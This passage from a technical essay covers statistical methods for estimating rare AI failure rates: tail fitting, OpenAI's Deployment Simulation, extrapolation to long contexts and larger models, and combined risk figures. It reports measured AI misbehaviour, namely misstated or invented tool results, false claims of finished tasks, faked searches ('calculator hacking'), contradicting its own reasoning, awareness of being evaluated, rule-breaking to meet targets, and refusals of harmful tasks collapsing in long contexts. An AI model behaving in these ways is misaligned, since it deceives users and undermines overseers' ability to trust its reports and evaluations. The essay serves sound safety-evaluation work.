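If 0.5% to 5% is a 90% range for B's share, c is about 0.7 and the crossover comes at about 115 exceedances, or 2,300 prompts from B. Beyond that, usage data would improve the estimate more than further testing. If the developer knows B's share to within about 10%, the crossover comes at about 5,600 exceedances. Estimating the shape as well makes the tail much less certain, so with c = 0.7 the crossover rises to about 1,000 exceedances.

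The linear relationship holds only when the category rates stay fixed. In the simulations in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, the error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the operational profile. The study used reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures seen during testing, so a wrong profile can distort the curve itself. A pooled tail fit has the same weakness, because the mix of test prompts affects its scale and shape.

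### Replaying past conversations

A developer with access to real traffic can avoid explicit weights by testing the new model on a random sample of past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI and called it Deployment Simulation. They randomly chose user messages from conversations with the previous model, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses. The share showing a given behaviour was the forecast of its rate after release, which they later measured with the same grader.

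The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 undesired behaviours, such as hateful content, false claims of having finished a task, and invented tool results. The sample excluded business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of data use. The sample's mix of conversations therefore describes only part of OpenAI's traffic.

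Over three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven.

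A harder test is to compare the simulation's forecast with the previous model's rate, which anyone with the old data can use as a forecast. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts by the probability each gave to the counts observed after release. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average, so the test did not support the hypothesis that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the results as rates per 100,000 responses.

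| Behaviour | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Presenting facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 23 | 45 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

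The simulation underestimated the rate of the first behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, by a factor of 21. Repeating the previous rate would have underestimated it by a factor of 3.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The average result depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Without the false facts in the second row, the simulation would have had the better average score. It also beat the old rate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on three of the nine that changed less. So the old rate is a strong forecast unless the new model behaves differently, in which case the simulation is more useful. The old rate is also of little use for a failure that the old model never produced.

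OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, which needs some qualification. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before release. It improved the simulation after release and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. Later corrections removed two mistakes. The comparison with the previous rate was not statistically significant in any of the three versions.

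### Changed prompts and simulated environments

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Any gap between those results and GPT-5.4's real behaviour comes from the simulated environment, since the model and the prompts are the same. Comparing those results with GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's prompts isolates the effect of the change in prompts.

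The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a sampling system that differed from the real product's, and has since corrected the difference. In post-stratification terms, this error belongs to the second sum, and perfect weights would not have removed it.

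The factor of 2.5 is also the best available evidence on how much a change in prompts between releases matters. It comes from one pair of releases of one chat product, and covers only behaviours common enough to measure directly. The rate of a rare failure that comes almost entirely from one small category could change by a larger factor, because it would be nearly proportional to that category's share of prompts.

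Later releases have not settled how accurate the forecasts are. In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. When GPT-5.5 was run on its own prompts, the environment alone produced a median error of 1.5x.

In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI treats the comparison as evidence about risk inside the company more than about outside use, because internal and outside use differ.

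### Public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can run the same procedure on public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and shared in exchange for free access. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

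The averages hide a large difference between kinds of use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the test on five models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. But for six behaviours closely tied to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

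Old public chats can therefore give rough weights for ordinary conversation, but they are a poor source for the share of long sessions with tools, which may have the heaviest tail.

### The limit on rarity

Deployment Simulation counts failures and does not extrapolate a tail. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The overall failure rate in the two-category example, one in 3.4 million, is about a seventeenth of that limit.

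Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and correct for this afterwards. A developer could also give the simulated responses a severity score and fit a tail for each category, using the same logs for prompts and weights. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. Errors in the environment would matter more here than when counting failures, because a small distortion of the highest scores can greatly change an extrapolated rate.

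### New uses and drift

Past traffic gives no weight to a use that did not exist. If a new feature will account for a share v of use and has an unknown failure rate r_new, the overall rate is

(1 − v)·R_old + v·r_new

Suppose v is 2%. If the new use is as safe as category A, the example's estimate stays at about 29 failures per 100 million uses. If it is as dangerous as category B, the estimate rises to 84. A test of 3,000 prompts from the new use with no failures would show only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000, so the new use could still account for up to 2,000 failures per 100 million total uses. The developer should report the new use's contribution separately, because combining it with the rest would hide how little evidence there is about it.

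Williams and colleagues likewise caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. Existing uses of a model also drift. In their data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more within a release than between one release and the next, although the largest changes were between releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic instead of averaging over a long period.

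After release, the developer can easily track the mix by labeling a random sample of conversations. A sample of 10,000 measures a 1% share with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, if the labels are accurate. The developer can also calculate in advance how far the mix can shift before the estimated failure rate exceeds the highest acceptable rate. If that limit is one in a million, B's share can rise to about 3.6%. Tracking shares does not detect changes within a category, so the developer also needs to test fresh prompts from each one.

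### Users who look for the weakest category

Some users want the model to fail and choose their prompts accordingly. Weights based on past usage don't apply to them, because they can put all their effort into whichever category the model fails on most often. If the developer fixes that category, these users can move to the next one.

Let a be the share of uses that come from such users, and r* the failure rate on the prompts they choose. The overall rate is

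(1 − a)·Σ_k w_k r_k + a·r*

If a is 0.1% and these users' prompts fail no more often than the average prompt in category B, they raise the overall rate by only about a tenth. But they can also search within a category for wordings that fail more often. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could raise its chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. If these users find prompts that fail once in 1,000 responses, they add one failure per million uses, more than three times the rate from everyone else.

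Random samples of ordinary prompts provide little information about r*, so the developer has to estimate it with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for prompts that cause failures. A rate per use can also understate the danger, since an attacker may need only one success. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, an attacker who samples 1,000 independent responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

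## Extrapolating beyond the tested range of a covariate

Red-teaming and random tests cover only the conditions that the developer tries. A developer may test contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and then release a product that accepts 512,000, or test a small model to learn about a larger one still in training. Estimating rare failures in these untested conditions requires extrapolating both from ordinary scores to extreme ones and from tested values of a covariate to untested ones.

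Extreme value theory supports only extrapolation to extreme scores. It justifies using a GPD at any fixed context length, but it doesn't constrain how σ and ξ change with length. The regression methods that Engelke and colleagues review therefore extrapolate the response at a given value of the predictors. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) treats extremes of the covariates as a separate problem. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, note that the distribution of the data does not determine what happens outside the range of the covariates. Any prediction there depends on an added assumption.

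### Four curves through the same two points

Suppose exceedances are exponentially distributed, with mean 1 at 2,000 tokens and 1.5 at 32,000, and the failure level is 15 above the threshold. The table shows four curves that pass through both of these points, extended to 512,000 tokens.

| Curve for the mean exceedance | Mean at 8,000 tokens | Mean at 512,000 tokens | Chance that an exceedance reaches 15 |
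|---|---|---|---|
| Power law up to 32,000 tokens, then a plateau | 1.22 | 1.50 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Straight line in the logarithm of length | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power law | 1.22 | 2.25 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Exponential in length | 1.08 | 985 | 0.98 |

The power law and the plateau differ 28-fold at 512,000 tokens but are identical throughout the tested range, so no amount of testing below 32,000 tokens can distinguish them. Even the straight line is hard to rule out. If the two end points were known exactly, a tester would still need about 19,000 exceedances at 8,000 tokens for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the power law, compared with about 530 for the exponential curve.

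Random error adds further uncertainty. With 100 exceedances at each of the two tested lengths, one standard error changes the power-law prediction by a factor of about 4.4. With 1,000 at each, that factor falls to 1.6, but the power-law and plateau predictions still differ by a factor of about 28. The table's predictions also depend on the share of prompts passing the threshold, and the distance from there to the failure level, staying the same at 512,000 tokens, and both could change.

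### What each type of model assumes

In a GPD regression with a linear model for log σ, the developer's choice of covariate determines the curve. The logarithm of context length gives the power law, while the length itself gives the exponential curve, with its absurd mean of 985.

Beyond the last tested point, a natural cubic spline continues as a straight line with the slope it has there. That slope can be very noisy. If it depends on 100 exceedances at 16,000 tokens and 100 at 32,000, its standard error is 0.14 per doubling of the context, while the true slope of log σ under the power law is 0.10. Over the four doublings to 512,000 tokens, changing the slope by one standard error changes the predicted mean by a factor of about 1.9. Splines without the straight-line constraint continue their last polynomial piece, which can bend sharply.

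Trees, including forests and boosted trees, predict a constant outside the tested range, because every context longer than the longest one tested falls in the same leaf. They therefore assume that the failure rate levels off. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) notes that analysts of insurance losses and fire risk often make the same assumption deliberately, or exclude points outside the range.

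How a neural network extrapolates depends on its design and training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a two-layer network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) quickly becomes linear in any direction outside the training data. The theorem does not apply to every network. A GELU unit, a smooth variant of ReLU, flattens on one side, yet the GELU network measured in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) diverged on both. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, trained networks with three to nine layers on air-pollution data from several random starting points. The networks' predictions agreed within the training range but varied widely outside it.

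### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen look for information about the untested range in the noise. The usual regression model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise η to the height of the curve, so scores at 32,000 tokens depend on g only at 32,000. Their model adds it to the covariate instead:

Y = g(X + η)

Some prompts of 32,000 tokens then behave like longer ones, and their scores contain information about g beyond the tested range. Engression uses this information by training a neural network to match the whole distribution of Y at each X, not just the mean or median.

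Suppose that g is nonlinear and always increasing, that the noise is symmetric and independent of X, and that it never exceeds η_max. With unlimited data, engression then recovers g up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest tested value. But the τ-quantile of Y at x is g(x + Q_τ(η)), where Q_τ(η) is the τ-quantile of the noise, so engression recovers that quantile only for

x ≤ x_max + η_max − Q_τ(η)

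As τ approaches 1, Q_τ(η) approaches η_max and the extra range shrinks to zero. For example, suppose X counts doublings of context length and the noise is uniform between −4 and 4 doublings. From tests up to 32,000 tokens, engression could recover the median score up to 512,000 tokens, but the 99th percentile only up to about 33,800. It could recover the score that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds only up to about 18 tokens beyond the tested range.

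The evidence is better for typical scores. Shen and Meinshausen ran 590 tests on real data from several fields, each time training on one end of a predictor's range and testing on the other. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error exceeded the best method's by more than 30% in 12% of the tests. The figure was 34% for linear regression, 62% for a quantile forest, and 22% and 41% for two ordinary neural networks. Engression can be wrong when the noise is added after the curve is applied, but in the quadratic example they analyzed, it extrapolated in roughly a straight line.

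### Progression

Buriticá and Engelke apply extreme value theory to the covariate as well as the response. They fit a GPD to the tails of both X and Y and use the fits to transform each variable to a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on either side. On this scale, they assume that the median of the transformed response Y* at a large value x* of the transformed covariate is approximately

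a·x* + b·(x*)^β

with a between −1 and 1 and β at least 0 but below 1. In practice they set β to zero, extend the resulting straight line, and transform back. The result can be a curve on the original scale.

They prove that the relative error in the median goes to zero as the threshold rises, out to a limit that depends on the tails of X and Y. The proof treats the parameters as known, so it doesn't account for estimation error. Their assumption holds for many models of the form Y = f(X) + ε, as long as the noise ε does not have a much heavier tail than f(X).

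In simulations with 1,000 observations and one covariate, progression and engression performed similarly. Beyond the tested range, both followed quadratic and cubic curves better than an ordinary forest, which predicts a constant there, or a local linear forest, which continues in a straight line. Progression overestimated the slope of the quadratic curve, and engression underestimated the slope of the cubic curve. With two covariates that had separate effects, progression was the most accurate method under every shift tested. With five covariates, two of which interacted, engression did best when a covariate's average shifted.

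Prompts fit these conditions poorly. Progression needs a covariate with no upper limit, but a model accepts a limited number of tokens, and the developer chooses which lengths to test. Progression also predicts only the median, so a developer who knew the median score at 512,000 tokens would still have to assume how the tail of the scores changes with length.

### Trends in flood models

Hydrologists have long disagreed about extrapolating along another covariate, time. A stationary flood model keeps its parameters fixed, while a non-stationary one lets them change from year to year and can extend the trend into the future. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, argue that the extra parameters can add enough uncertainty to cancel the benefit of modeling the change. For practical design, they recommend stationary models with uncertainty estimates that allow for long runs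 of high or low years.

In the context-length example, suppose the power law is correct but the developer doesn't know it. With fewer than about 24 exceedances at each of the two tested lengths, using the 32,000-token estimate of the mean for 512,000 tokens gives a smaller typical error than extending the trend.

Luke and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*. They split 1,250 records of annual peak river flow in the United States and compared how well stationary and non-stationary models predicted floods outside the fitted period. They concluded that the evidence supports an "updated stationarity thesis". One way to update a stationary model is to hold its parameters at their latest values, which for context length corresponds to the plateau.

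Other comparisons also give little support for adding trend parameters alone. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) used cross-validation to compare three models of extreme rainfall on the western Gulf Coast. The model with a separate trend at each station predicted worst. A model that pooled the stations and let their parameters vary with covariates did about as well as a pooled model with no trend, so most of the improvement over separate trends probably came from pooling. Trends can also reverse. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (2014) reports that local trends are everywhere in long records but do not keep going in one direction.

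Allowing for change over time helps in some places. *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* (2025) used 84 American river gauges with more than 100 years of data each. Splitting a record at the point where floods changed abruptly improved the estimates, though the improvement depended on the region and type of site. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, accept a non-stationary model when the analyst knows how a cause has changed, such as the share of a river basin covered by cities. Without that information, they recommend a stationary model.

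By that standard, a fitted trend in context length is weak grounds for extrapolation unless the developer understands what causes the trend. But unlike a hydrologist, who cannot observe future floods, a developer can test a prompt of 512,000 tokens today.

### Refusals in long contexts

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four models refused harmful tasks as the context grew. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 random tokens after each task (up to 800,000 for one model).

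| Model | Refusal rate as the context grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% without padding, much lower at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Slightly lower up to 50,000 tokens, then a jump near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | Very high throughout |

A smooth curve would have predicted little of this. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise quickly only after 10,000 tokens, so a curve fitted to shorter contexts would have missed the increase. A logistic curve in the logarithm of length, drawn through 5% at 10,000 tokens and 40% at 200,000, predicts 68% at 800,000, but the actual rate fell. Only GPT-5 matched a simple forecast of no change.

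The size of the drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate is unclear, because Hadeliya and colleagues give a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens in their abstract but describe it as half the original rate in their results. A drop in refusals also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because an agent that can no longer use its tools fails at a task without refusing it. Grok's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, even on harmless tasks, and reached zero at 200,000.

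The test used at most 44 harmful tasks, so a rate of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise from 5%. All four models date from 2025, so the specific rates probably do not apply to current models. Random padding may also differ from real long conversations. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) instead scatters fragments of a harmful request through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, so the model has to piece the request together. Comparable measurements by session length are harder to find.

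### Trends with model size

Some averages change smoothly with model size. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) fitted straight lines in the logarithm of size to 18 open-source models. The rate of safe plans rose 0.45 times as fast as the rate of workable ones, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.55. A separate measure, safety intention, stayed between 38% and 57% at all sizes. These lines describe models already tested, so they are not evidence that the trend would hold for larger ones.

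Whether larger models behave better or worse can depend on the model family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The larger model behaved worse in one family and better in another. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collected published trends for several types of risk and also found trends in both directions, mostly based on comparisons of two to five model sizes.

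Canale also measured the training compute needed to bring the rate of unwanted answers below a target in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For risky stated dispositions, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.48 over the whole range, but the local exponent approached 1 among the largest models. For a model ten times larger, an exponent of 0.48 predicts three times the compute, while an exponent of 1 predicts ten times.

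Canale proves that this error is systematic if the quantity is a sum of power laws with positive weights. The term with the largest exponent may be negligible in small models but eventually dominates, so a fit to small models underestimates growth in large ones. The slowest-decaying category eventually dominates a pooled tail for the same reason.

### Testing the far end

A modest test at the longest context, 512,000 tokens, can help distinguish between possible values of the mean exceedance there, which no amount of testing at shorter contexts can do. If the mean is either 1.5 or 2.25, about 48 exceedances give an 80% chance of telling which. At a 95th-percentile threshold, that takes about 960 prompts, or 490 million input tokens. The developer should also test a few lengths between the shorter contexts and the longest one, since Grok's collapse happened within a single doubling of context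 length.

Where such a test is too expensive, the developer should report results for several curves. Suppose 1% of uses have 512,000 tokens, the rest have 2,000, and 5% of scores pass the threshold at either length. The overall rate is about 4 failures per 100 million uses with the plateau and 65 with the power law. Pfister and Bühlmann's approach instead gives bounds by assuming that the curve changes no faster outside the tested range than inside it. If log σ rose by between 0 and 0.2 per doubling in the tested range, the mean at 512,000 tokens would lie between 1.5 and 3.3. Between those two bounds, the chance that an exceedance reaches the failure level differs by a factor of about 250.

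With a range that wide, it may be better to limit the claim or the product. The developer can report a failure rate for contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, along with the share of use that involves longer contexts, or cap the context at the longest length tested. The developer can't run an equivalent test for model size until the larger model exists. Results from smaller models can help the developer choose which categories to examine first, but the developer has to estimate the failure rate from tests of the larger model.

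## Combining conditional tails into one risk figure

Once each category has a fitted tail and a share of use, the person deciding whether to release the model usually wants one number. Several are available, and the most useful one depends on the kind of harm.

### Six figures from one mixture

As before, w_k is category k's share of use and S_k(z) is the probability that a prompt from category k scores above z. The table shows six possible risk figures for the two-category example. Scores are measured from the threshold, the failure level is z = 15, N = 10 million uses and m = 1 million.

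| Figure | Formula | Separate tails | Pooled exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate, R | Σ_k w_k S_k(z) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Expected failures in N uses | N·R | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| Chance of at least one failure in N uses | 1 − (1 − R)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−NR) | 95% | 16% |
| Score x that one use in m exceeds | solve Σ_k w_k S_k(x) = 1/m | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Mean score among uses above x | x + m·Σ_k w_k ∫ₓ^∞ S_k(y) dy | 14.6 | 11.9 |
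| Worst category's failure rate | max_k S_k(z) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | none |

The expected number of failures suits harms that add up, such as deleted files, while the chance of at least one failure suits harms where a single case is unacceptable. Civil aviation regulators use the second kind of standard, requiring catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire working life of all aircraft of a type (Strigini and Wright, 2014, *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*). To keep the chance of any failure below 5% over ten million uses, a developer would need a failure rate below 5 in a billion, about 57 times lower than in the example.

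The mean score above x, which insurers call expected shortfall, reflects how bad the worst cases are. It needs a score with meaningful units, such as tokens or money. It is also infinite if any category has a GPD shape of 1 or more, however small that category's share of use.

If the score is an elicitation probability, a prompt below the failure level can still cause a failure. Jones and colleagues therefore define aggregate risk as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th prompt. They found that this risk can be high even when every prompt's probability is low. For example, if ten million prompts each have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To include categories, the developer replaces S_k(z) in the first three rows with the average elicitation probability in category k.

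### Why quantiles do not average

There is no shortcut for calculating the fourth row. Averaging the categories' one-in-a-million scores, weighted by use, gives 10.9 instead of 12.7. When the tails are exponential and the same share of prompts passes the threshold in each category, this average exactly equals the pooled exponential's quantile, so averaging quantiles loses everything gained by fitting separate tails.

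The correct method is to add the probabilities at a trial score and adjust the score until the sum equals 1/m. The answer always lies between the lowest and highest category quantiles, so repeatedly halving that interval finds it quickly. The error from averaging grows as failures get rarer. At one in ten million, the average is 13.3 and the true quantile is 17.1.

### From return periods to design life

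Hydrologists long summarized flood risk with the T-year return level, the water level that the year's highest flood has a 1/T chance of exceeding. If conditions stay constant and years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in N years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N, so T also determines the risk over any longer period. Once the climate or land use changes, a single T no longer determines that risk.

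*Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) examines two attempts to keep the old concept of a 100-year level. One defines it as the level that floods exceed once on average over the next 100 years. This always implies about a 63% chance of at least one exceedance in that period, which is far too high for a dike. The n-year level in *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021), a quantile of the average of n yearly distributions, implies about the same chance over n years.

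The other attempt uses the expected wait until the first exceedance, which depends on what happens after the structure is gone. For a hypothetical dike, the expected wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops after 2064.

Their replacement states a period and a probability. If G_t is the distribution function of the highest water level in year t, the design life level x for a 5% risk solves

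G₁(x) · G₂(x) · … · G_N(x) = 0.95

For the dike, the 5% level for 2015–2064 is 11.5 metres, compared with 10.9 metres if conditions stayed as they were in 2015. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) applies the same idea to offshore wind farms. It chooses the wave conditions that give a 30-year structure a 74% overall chance of survival, the same as under a constant 1% annual risk. A variant instead limits the risk in the worst single year.

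### A deployment with a changing mix

For a language model, the period is the time until its replacement, and the mix of uses can change every month. If month t has N_t uses and category shares w_kt, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − exp(−Σ_t N_t Σ_k w_kt S_k(z))

Suppose a model is used 100,000 times a month for a year, and category B's share of uses starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point each month.

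| | Constant mix | B's share rises to 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the year | 0.35 | 1.26 |
| Chance of at least one in the year | 30% | 72% |
| Chance of at least one in the last month | 2.9% | 17% |
| Score with a 5% chance of any exceedance in the year | 18.8 | 21.4 |

If the category tails stay fixed and failures are independent, the yearly figures depend only on the total number of uses in each category, not their order. A developer therefore has to forecast volume as well as shares, since a month with twice as many users gets twice the weight. The monthly figures show when the risk becomes too high. Dike builders usually have to accept a rise in risk in advance, but a developer can withdraw a feature or retest the model before the last month.

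### Failures that arrive together

The formulas so far assume that failures are independent, but failures can cluster. An agent that misreads an instruction may delete files ten times in one session, and a broken search tool can cause failures in thousands of sessions at once. For the same expected number of failures, clustering lowers the chance of having any. If clusters occur independently and contain c failures on average, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−NR/c).

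| Average failures per cluster | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Average number if any occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 44% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 14% | 21 |

Counting sessions instead of responses deals with clusters inside a session. It does nothing about a cause that many sessions share.

Strigini and Wright analyze the shared cause as a single failure rate Q that applies to every use but that nobody knows exactly. If its mean is q, the expected number of failures in t uses is tq however uncertain Q is. The chance of no failure is different. Because (1 − Q)^t is a convex function of Q,

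(1 − q)^t ≤ P(no failure in t uses) ≤ 1 − q

The lower bound applies when Q is certain to equal q, and the upper bound applies when the system either always fails or never does. In an example from Strigini and Wright, a system with a precisely known failure rate of 1 in 10,000 survives 1,000 uses with probability 0.905. A second system has a mean failure rate of 1 in 100, but that mean comes almost entirely from a 1% chance that the system fails on nearly every use, so it survives 1,000 uses with probability close to 0.99.

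Putting the mean rate into the formula for the chance of at least one failure is therefore a cautious approximation. But a decision-maker who looks only at that chance would prefer the second system, even though its expected number of failures is 100 times as high. If a language model stays in service after its first failure, the decision should also take the expected number of failures into account.

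When failures cluster, a first failure also raises the expected number of later ones. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (2019) measures how much one extreme flood raises the chance of another later in the same season. If an AI model's unknown shared failure rate follows a gamma distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, a failure on the first day doubles the expected number of failures over the rest of the deployment.

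### Carrying uncertainty through to the figure

Uncertainty in the tail parameters also raises the expected number of failures. If B's mean exceedance is equally likely to be 10% higher or 10% lower than estimated, B's failure rate averaged over the two cases is 1.2 times the original estimate.

For exponential tails, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, give an exact formula for this average, using a prior that favours no particular scale. If n exceedances add up to s, the level that a new one passes with probability α is s(α^(−1/n) − 1). Solving for the probability of passing level x gives

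(1 + x/s)^(−n)

This is a GPD with shape 1/n, so uncertainty about an exponential's mean produces a heavy tail, just as mixing prompts with different means does. The table shows the formula's results for category B, assuming that its observed exceedances average exactly 2.

| Exceedances from B | Chance that an exceedance reaches 15 | Expected failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 51 |
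| 20 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 8.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 |
| 500 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 |
| Mean known exactly | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 |

With five exceedances, the result depends mostly on the prior. The partial-pooling prior used earlier gave 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ from the same five exceedances, about one-fortieth of the result here.

The case for averaging over the parameters is strongest when a developer wants to set a level, such as a token limit. Jewson and colleagues simulated 50 yearly maxima from a GEV, estimated the 200-year level by maximum likelihood, and found that new values exceeded it 2.24 times as often as they should. Averaging removed the error exactly for the exponential and greatly reduced it for the GEV and GPD, where no exact solution exists. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) reports similar results from simulated 50-year records for maxima over as many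 as 100,000 years. Even with 122 years of data from De Bilt in the Netherlands, averaging shortened the GEV estimate of the 2018 heatwave's return period from 90 years to 34.

*Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2011) describes a second remedy, which is to keep the simple estimate but aim for a stricter probability. A developer who has 20 exponentially distributed exceedances and wants only one new exceedance in 10,000 to pass a limit would have to aim for one in 120,000.

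Neither remedy gives an unbiased failure rate at a fixed level. With 20 exceedances and a failure level that is above the threshold by ten times the true mean excess, the simple estimate averages nearly four times the true rate over repeated tests. Averaging over the uncertainty gives about 13 times the true rate. Jewson and colleagues accept such bias because they care whether events happen as often as predicted across many different problems. A developer with one fixed failure level should report the simple estimate, the averaged one and a range.

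With several categories, simulation is the easiest way to get that range. The developer repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a set of category shares from their distribution.
2. Draw the tail parameters of all categories from their joint posterior distribution.
3. Compute R, then the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one.

The draws have to be joint because categories often share parameters. If ten categories share a shape parameter, an error in it moves all ten failure rates in the same direction. Independent draws would let the errors partly cancel and make the range too narrow.

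The next table shows results for the two-category example, with 100 exceedances from B. In the last row, B's share also varies, following the earlier Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 400.

| Uncertainty included | Expected failures | 90% range | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | | 95% |
| B's mean exceedance | 3.8 | 0.9 to 9 | 89% |
| B's mean exceedance and share of use | 3.8 | 0.7 to 11 | 86% |

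Extra uncertainty raises the expected number of failures but lowers the chance of at least one, because it adds a few scenarios with many failures, which raise the average, and more scenarios with hardly any. Substituting the averaged value of 3.8 for NR in 1 − e^(−NR) would give 98%, which is a cautious overestimate, as Strigini and Wright's inequality implies.

### Groups that the overall figure hides

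In the two-category example, someone who makes 1,000 requests in category B has a 2.7% chance of experiencing a failure, compared with 0.0015% for someone who makes 1,000 requests in category A. The overall rate describes neither person's risk well. If B made up only 0.01% of use, the overall rate would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, barely above A's rate, but the risk to B's users would be unchanged.

Whether a single total is enough depends on who suffers the harm. If a model gives out instructions for a weapon, the victims are mostly outsiders, and it makes little difference to them which category the request came from, so the total number of failures is the right figure. If an agent deletes its own user's files, the harm falls on the people in that category, who may all speak one language or rely on one tool. A low overall rate does not protect them, so the developer should set a limit for each category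 as well as for the total.

The worst category's rate is subject to the selection bias described earlier, so a developer with many small categories should confirm the rate on fresh prompts before restricting the product.
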